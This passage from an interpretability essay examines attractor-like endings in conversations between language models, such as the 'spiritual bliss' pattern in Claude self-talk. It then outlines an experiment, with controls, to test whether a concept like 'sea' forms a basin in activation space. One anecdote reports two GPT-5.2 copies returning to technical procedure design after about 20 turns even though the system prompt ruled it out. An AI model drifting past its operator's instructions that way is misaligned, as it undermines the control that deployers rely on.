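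Ko and Geiping also measured how far a model's endpoint shifts toward its partner's when two different models talk. They drew a line from the model's self-play endpoint to its partner's and calculated how far along it the model's mixed endpoint lay, from 0 for no movement toward the partner to 1 for the partner's position. The averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. The mixed endpoints also lay off the line, at a distance of 0.73 to 0.89 of its length.

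Chance alone can produce numbers like these. In a space with many dimensions, three points drawn independently from one round cloud form a nearly equilateral triangle. The third point then lies 0.5 of the way along the line between the other two and 0.87 of that line's length to the side. The models' endings do differ, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole result. But a model whose endings vary a lot between runs will look easy to pull even if its partner has no influence. Using a second self-play debate in place of the mixed one would show how much pull to expect by chance.

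The evidence from conversational habits doesn't have this problem. A separate language model rated every turn for eight traits. In self-play, Claude Haiku scored 0.33 out of 1 for commenting on the conversation itself, while the next-highest model scored 0.12. Haiku's partners also commented on the conversation more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Some of this may be ordinary politeness, since answering a remark about the conversation means talking about the conversation too.

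### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model in May 2025. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude, the models first explored philosophical questions, then thanked each other at length, and finally exchanged symbols and a very small set of words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

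How common the pattern is depends on what one counts. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of later tests by Anthropic, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but it dominated about 35% of Opus 4's conversations and 72% of Sonnet 4's. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the 90%, because a conversation can include philosophy without being mainly about consciousness.

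Later models ended up on other topics. Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether it was merely performing (46%), and Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50%), which agrees with Ko and Geiping's ratings. The pattern therefore isn't a general result of connecting two language models, or even two Claude models.

In informal comparisons posted online in 2026, different companies' models also reached different endings. In one, two copies of GPT-5.2 were told to talk about climbing but gradually turned to designing technical procedures. In an open-ended conversation where the system prompt ruled out such design work, the models returned to it after about 20 turns. These are anecdotes from a handful of opening prompts, with no fixed measure of what counts as the same ending.

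### Whose space is it?

Ko and Geiping use "representation space" and "latent space" to refer to vectors from SBERT, which converts finished text into numbers and is separate from the models that were talking. Two models that wrote the same reply would get the same vector, however different their activations were. Wang and colleagues compared strings of characters, and the accounts of the bliss pattern are based on transcripts, so none of this work shows where the models' own activations went.

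The studies of repetition loops did examine activations, but it is hard to interpret activations that return close to their earlier values. In an ordinary transformer, activations depend only on the weights and the text so far, so repeated text tends to produce similar activations. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that the activations of two reasoning models collapsed into cycles during loops. One of its analyses represented each sentence by its average activation in the last layer. If the same sentences keep repeating, these averages should nearly repeat too, even in a model without attractor basins.

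A change in the activations before the text changes would be more informative. Deng and colleagues found one in a different kind of failure, in which a model suddenly switches to Chinese in the middle of a reply. In all five models they tested, a Chinese-language feature grew gradually stronger over the tokens before the first Chinese one. Subtracting the feature just before the switch made switching less common. Chinese words in the reply can't have caused the rise, because there weren't any yet. But the rise doesn't show a pull towards a stable state, since earlier text in another language may have made Chinese more likely.

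*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports that disturbing the residual stream at a single step while a model writes could turn a correct answer into a false one in as many as 87.5% of cases. A single-step intervention at layer 20 corrected a false answer at most 29% of the time, and recovery needed intervention over several steps. The paper interprets this to mean that the false answer has a wide, deep basin and the correct answer has a shallow one.

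A simpler reason for the difference is that most questions have many wrong answers and few right ones, so a random change will usually break a working calculation but seldom repair a broken one. Also, once the model has written a false word, that word stays in the context and makes later text that agrees with it more likely. The false answer may then persist because of the text, even if no region of activation space acts as an attractor for it.

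Ko and Geiping cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in activation space, the "Assistant Axis", along which models drift away from their usual helpful character in long conversations. This connects a change in conversation with a change in activations, but activations can keep drifting without approaching an attractor.

### Amplified preference or stable state?

The main alternative to a special attractor for bliss is that Claude mildly prefers mystical topics, and two copies of it reinforce this preference in each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that this made Claude "kind of a hippie". If each reply is slightly more mystical than the last, a long conversation will end up much more mystical than it began.

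This explanation fits the differences between models, because different training would give each its own preference to amplify. But it doesn't fit what happened when Ko and Geiping let copies of a model discuss a topic without assigned positions. The copies' opinions settled at a level that depended on the model and didn't keep getting more extreme. Either the feedback amplifies only some traits, or something limits it.

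Amplification and attraction can also occur together, since an urn with g = 2 amplifies early differences until it reaches a stable state. Researchers need to test whether the conversation has a state to which it returns. Suppose a single number x measures how mystical a conversation is, starting at 0. One rule adds 0.1 to x each turn, and another replaces x with 0.8x + 0.6. After 30 turns, x is about 3 under both rules, but only the second rule has an attractor.

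Pushing each conversation back by 1 and waiting ten turns would tell the two rules apart. The conversation following the first rule would still be 1 behind an undisturbed copy, while the one following the second would be only 0.11 behind. Starting both at 5 would also work, because the first would climb to 8 while the second would fall back to 3. In practice, researchers could open a conversation with a transcript more mystical than any Claude normally reaches and see whether the conversation calms down. They could also replace one copy of Claude with a plainer model for a few turns, then bring the copy back. If the conversation stayed permanently less mystical, that would be evidence against a strong attractor.

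The closest existing experiment is in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026), a single-author preprint. Kaplanski had GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps, inserted foreign text along the way, and grouped the results by text embeddings. Inserting about 40 tokens was enough for half of the runs to end in a different group from an undisturbed copy. However, two undisturbed copies of the same run already ended in different groups 35% of the time because of random sampling alone. The largest effect beyond this baseline was 32 percentage points.

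The loops were more likely to return to their original group when the program deleted older text. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, an insertion of 400 tokens left about 36% of the runs outside their original group at the end. When it kept the whole history, this rose to about half, and to between 75% and 80% for insertions of 1,500 tokens or more. Much of the apparent return to a stable state therefore came from deleting the inserted text. The runs that kept the inserted text behaved more like the urn with g = 1, in which a push has a lasting effect.

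One of Kaplanski's results doesn't fit an urn model that only counts uses. For long insertions, repeating the same passage pushed fewer runs out of their group (54% to 58%) than inserting varied passages of the same total length (74% to 79%). He suggests that obvious repetition makes it easier for the model to recover. If he is right, variety in the mentions of a concept may matter as much in the context as it did in training.

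## How to test whether a concept has a basin

Testing whether a concept such as the sea has a basin requires measuring activations, because a transcript can show only that the model keeps returning to the concept. Every way of measuring activations can give a false positive, so each concept needs several tests. Nobody seems to have run them all on a single concept yet, but existing methods are enough to design such an experiment. Llama 3.1 8B is a reasonable first model because many earlier studies used it.

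### Prompts about the sea

The experiment needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "After lunch they walked down to the sea and" and the same prompt with "road" instead of "sea". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used at least 30 pairs for each concept. The pairs should vary in style and subject, and some should suggest the sea without naming it, for example by mentioning a tide or a lighthouse. Otherwise the experiment may find a region for the word "sea" rather than for the concept.

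The replacement words should differ from pair to pair, because a direction made only from "sea" and "road" would also point away from roads. Each replacement should be about as common in the training text as the word it replaces. Both prompts in a pair should end in the same token, so that their activations at the last position are identical before the first layer.

Researchers should keep half of the pairs for testing, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction can separate almost any 60 prompts into any two groups, even random ones.

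### Finding the sea's direction

The simplest candidate is the average activation of the sea prompts minus the average of their partners. Suppose the sea contributes the same vector of length 3 to every difference, and incidental effects add a vector of length 10 in a random direction for each pair. Averaging over 30 pairs shrinks the incidental part to about 1.8, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true direction. With 120 pairs, the similarity would be 0.96.

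Massive activations can distort this direction. These are unusually large values that early feedforward sublayers write into a few coordinates at certain tokens, often regardless of the text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that, because of these values, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance between activations. In Llama 3.1 8B it accounted for 97%, but only 3% after they excluded the first token of each text. In Qwen2.5 7B it still accounted for 99.7% after that exclusion. Researchers should therefore leave the first token out of their measurements and repeat each one with the dominant direction removed.

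The first token still has to stay in the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues warn that the activation vector at a position with no context can itself become extremely long.

If the direction doesn't separate the held-out sea prompts from their partners, the researchers haven't found the model's representation of the sea, so the later steps can't test whether the concept has a basin.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

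A sparse autoencoder offers a second candidate. It is a small network that learns to copy activations by way of a list of features. Its encoder calculates a strength for each feature, and most strengths have to be zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation:

activation ≈ fixed vector + sum over features of (strength × the feature's direction)

Delisle and Tan's autoencoders had four times as many features as there are numbers in an activation, and kept only the 64 strongest features for each activation. For Llama, that means 16,384 features. Researchers can look for a feature that is active on the sea prompts but not on their partners, and use its direction.

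A feature found by a sparse autoencoder may be an accident of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists several ways sparse autoencoders fail, including duplicate features and features that split a concept into parts. One feature might respond to the sea in holiday reviews and another to the sea in accounts of naval battles.

Delisle and Tan trained their autoencoders several times from different random starting weights. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They trace this to the dominant direction, which an autoencoder can rebuild in many ways. The vector (2, 0), for example, is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), but also of (1, 3) and (1, −3).

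Removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoders raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in the affected models from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Across all features, the rate was still only 44% to 68%, so a candidate sea feature should appear in a second autoencoder trained on the same model. A high overall reconstruction score is not enough, because one set of autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

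### Neurons or learned features?

A single feedforward unit, or neuron, also supplies a direction, that of the vector it contributes. Whether a neuron could represent the sea came into public dispute in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in an essay that neurons are far easier to interpret than most researchers had believed. The blog thezvi quotes his estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole seems to be the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity.

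The estimate comes from a preliminary audit. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda replied that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also worries researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that responds strongly to the sea might also respond weakly to many other things, and moving an activation along its vector would then change more than the concept of the sea.

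Firmer evidence shows that neurons are useful units for some tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference, even with the other neurons held at their average activity. Explaining the preference took about as few neurons as autoencoder features. The 200 neurons are not a single direction, though, and the sea's representation in the residual stream may likewise combine contributions from many neurons in several layers.

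A neuron with several meanings doesn't prove superposition either, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If two features lie along the diagonals of a two-dimensional space and two neurons lie along its axes, each neuron will respond to both features, even though there are as many dimensions as features. The dispute therefore doesn't settle which direction to use. It makes sense to start with the difference between averages, then repeat the experiment with an autoencoder feature and with the neurons that respond most to the sea. If only one of these reveals a boundary, the result may depend more on the direction chosen than on the concept of the sea.

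### Do the prompts draw together?

The next step is to measure how far the held-out sea prompts lie from their own centre at each layer, and to do the same for their partners:

relative spread = average distance of sea prompts from their centre ÷ average distance of partners from theirs

This ratio is exactly 1 at layer 0 because both prompts in a pair end in the same token. If every activation then grows by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change. If a layer adds the same "sea" vector to the activations of all the sea prompts, their spread doesn't change either. Scaling each activation to the same length first, as cosine similarity does, would make such a shared addition look like convergence.

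A relative spread that stays near 1 at every layer would count against a basin. A fall would not by itself show that the sea prompts moved closer together. If their spread grows from 10 to 12 while their partners' grows from 10 to 30, the relative spread falls from 1 to 0.4 even though the sea prompts have moved apart. This result would fit the operational definition of a basin but not attraction to a common state, so researchers should report both spreads and their ratio.

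If the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance, halving every distance in the other directions reduces the overall distances by only about 1%.

### Do displaced activations return?

Clusters alone don't show attraction, so researchers also have to disturb activations. They could rotate a held-out sea activation at layer 16 by 10°, 20° and 40°, in many random directions and along the sea direction, then measure its distance from the undisturbed activation at each later layer. If this distance never shrinks, the activation isn't returning.

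A test for a basin has to compare the disturbed run with the undisturbed one. Suppose a disturbance lowers the amount of the sea direction from 4 to 3, and attention then adds 2 from earlier words in both runs. The disturbed value rises to 5, which looks like a recovery, but the undisturbed value rises to 6, so the gap is still 1.

Disturbing artificial activations shows whether resistance to disturbance depends on the activation being real. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations in GPT-2 from autoencoder features. In one version, they replaced each of the roughly 21 active features in a real activation with another that was active about as often, and kept the original feature's strength. In another, they chose features whose angles to the strongest feature matched those in the real activation.

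Neither version had plateaus as flat as those around real activations. The second did about as well as random activations with realistic averages and correlations, and the first did worse. But when Giglemiani and colleagues passed real activations through the autoencoder, the reconstructions did have plateaus. The difference therefore came mainly from how they combined the features, not from reconstruction errors.

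In their later L^p test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a model can respond specially to individual autoencoder features. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a feature can matter by itself even if an arbitrary combination of features is unlike anything the model encounters. The L^p result also seems fairly safe from the instability that Delisle and Tan found, because about 90% of the most important features in the same model, Gemma-2-9B, recurred between runs, though that figure comes from a different layer. For the sea, real sea activations are a better starting point than a sea feature added to an arbitrary set of other features, but the artificial activations are useful for comparison. If both return equally well, the effect is not specific to the sea.

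### Reading contraction from singular values

Repeating this for every possible small disturbance would take too long, but we can approximate the results with a matrix J, the Jacobian of the block of layers at a given activation. Multiplying a small disturbance to that activation by J gives approximately the block's effect on it. J has to be computed at one activation in one text, not averaged over many texts as in the Jacobian lens.

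J turns a small sphere of disturbances into an ellipsoid. The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the sphere along the ellipsoid's main axes. If the largest singular value is below 1, every small disturbance shrinks.

Eigenvalues are a tempting substitute, because they determine whether a repeated map settles. An eigenvalue is the factor by which J multiplies a vector that stays on the same line. But consider the matrix

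| | |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

which turns a disturbance (a, b) into (0.5a + 4b, 0.5b). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, which suggests that disturbances halve. Yet (0, 1) becomes (4, 0.5), so its length grows from 1 to 4.03. The singular values, 4.06 and 0.06, reveal this growth.

If the same matrix were applied repeatedly, the disturbance would eventually disappear, but it would take six steps to become shorter than it was at the start. In a transformer, the next layer is different. Suppose it turns (a, b) into (0.5a, 4a + 0.5b), so both its eigenvalues are again 0.5. It turns (4, 0.5) into (2, 16.25). The disturbance has grown 16-fold in two layers, even though all their eigenvalues are below 1, which would normally indicate contraction.

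To correct for lengthening, researchers can divide the singular values by the ratio of the activation's length after the block to its length before it. They should also report the uncorrected values, because only those show whether points come closer together.

Singular values at the sea activation are not enough to establish a basin. In Finlayson and colleagues' experiments, the barriers between activations distinguished real activations from artificial ones, but the speed at the activations did not. The Jacobian is therefore most useful at points between a sea activation and its partner. If the block stretches the path no more in the middle than near the ends, that is evidence against two separate basins. Singular values also describe only very small disturbances, so they can't replace the larger rotations.

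### Looking for a boundary

Researchers can use the sphere probe to trace the whole path from a sea activation to its partner. They would insert perhaps 50 points along the path and record how far the activation moves a few layers later. If a plot of that distance against position on the path is a straight line, there is no boundary.

A barrier alone is weak evidence, since Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between random pairs of real activations. The test therefore needs a comparison path between two sea prompts that differ in another word, such as "lunch" and "dinner". These prompts should be about as far apart as the sea prompt and its partner. If the barrier between them is just as high, it isn't specific to the sea. Choosing pairs for which the model predicts similar next words also helps, because otherwise the barrier may separate two predictions rather than two concepts.

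The measurement should use distances between activations as well as the KL divergence of the output. Giglemiani and colleagues got step-shaped KL curves even when they changed the activation evenly right before the output matrix, where no later layers could have produced a plateau. A two-token vocabulary shows why. If a disturbance steadily lowers one token's log-odds from 4 to 0, the KL divergence has reached only 2% of its final value a quarter of the way along.

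### From the boundary to the word

To test whether the basin controls expression, researchers would move the partner's activation towards the sea in small steps and add up the probabilities of words such as "sea", "ocean" and "waves". They should fix the list in advance and convert the total to log-odds, since probabilities can produce an S-shaped curve even without a basin. If the basin controls expression, the log-odds should change little before the boundary, jump there, and then level off. A steady rise would suggest that the direction changes the words' probabilities without a basin.

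Words matched for frequency but unrelated to the sea provide a baseline. If "church" and "winter" gain as much probability as "ocean", the intervention has merely made common nouns more likely.

Adding up probabilities is also better than counting how often a sea word is the top prediction, because that will be rare. The choice of measure changes how large an effect looks. Finlayson and colleagues' 19% reduction in non-Chinese output was measured by top predictions. On the same text, the total probability of non-Chinese tokens fell by only 12%, from 10.43% to 9.17%.

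If there is a boundary but the sea words don't become more likely beyond it, the concept of the sea may still have a basin. The result would count only against the idea that the basin makes the model mention the sea.

### Adding the sea to the context

For the last step, researchers would write 16-sentence passages in which 0, 1, 4 or 16 sentences mention the sea. The other sentences would mention things with equally common names, and every passage would end with the same neutral prompt. The passages should be the same length, so that adding mentions of the sea doesn't also add text.

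An earlier mention can move the activation towards the sea, shift the boundary, or raise a word's logit directly. To separate these effects, researchers should take a non-sea and a sea activation from passages without any mentions, choose points along one path between them, and insert the same points into all four contexts. If the context enlarges the basin, the boundary will move towards the non-sea end as mentions accumulate, as it did in the toy map, where the extra input moved it from 0 to −0.3. If the sea words become more likely but the boundary doesn't move, the context must be making them more likely in another way.

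The most obvious alternative explanation to a basin is that the model is copying words from the passage. To control for this, researchers could use passages that contain the word "sea" and count only related words that haven't appeared, such as "waves". They should also plot each passage separately, because an average could hide abrupt jumps.

### What the controls rule out

Each control keeps some property of the real data and removes another:

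| Control | How to make it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched activations | Give random directions realistic lengths | Treating an effect of length as one of content |
| Shuffled activations | Exchange each coordinate separately between real activations | Treating the usual range of each coordinate as structure |
| Covariance-matched activations | Draw random points with the same averages and correlations | Treating ordinary correlations as a basin |
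| Random directions | Disturb the activation equally far in arbitrary directions | Treating a general response as one to the sea |
| Held-out prompts | Test on pairs that didn't supply the direction | Mistaking a fit to noise for a concept |
| Frequency-matched words | Compare "sea" with equally common words | Treating an effect of frequency as one of meaning |
| Several models | Repeat everything with different weights and designs | Generalising from one model's peculiarities |

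Shuffled activations are worth including alongside covariance-matched ones because shuffling keeps the extreme values of individual coordinates, while sampling from a normal distribution largely loses them.

Random directions are a weak control because real activations share so much structure that even a meaningless direction calculated from them can score higher than a random one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that separated correct from incorrect continuations. The researchers measured how much of it lay in the part of the space that their disturbances had covered, and the share was higher than for 99.99% of random directions. But when they shuffled the labels "correct" and "incorrect" and calculated new directions from the same data, nearly 97% of those scored higher than the original. The sea experiment should therefore include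 directions calculated after shuffling the labels that mark which prompts are about the sea.

Testing several models also guards against technical differences, such as the one between Llama's and Qwen's massive activations. OLMo would be a good addition because its training text is public, so researchers can count how often each word occurs. It would also be useful to test an untrained copy of each model. If the procedure found a basin for the concept "sea" in an untrained copy, it would probably be detecting something other than an effect of training.
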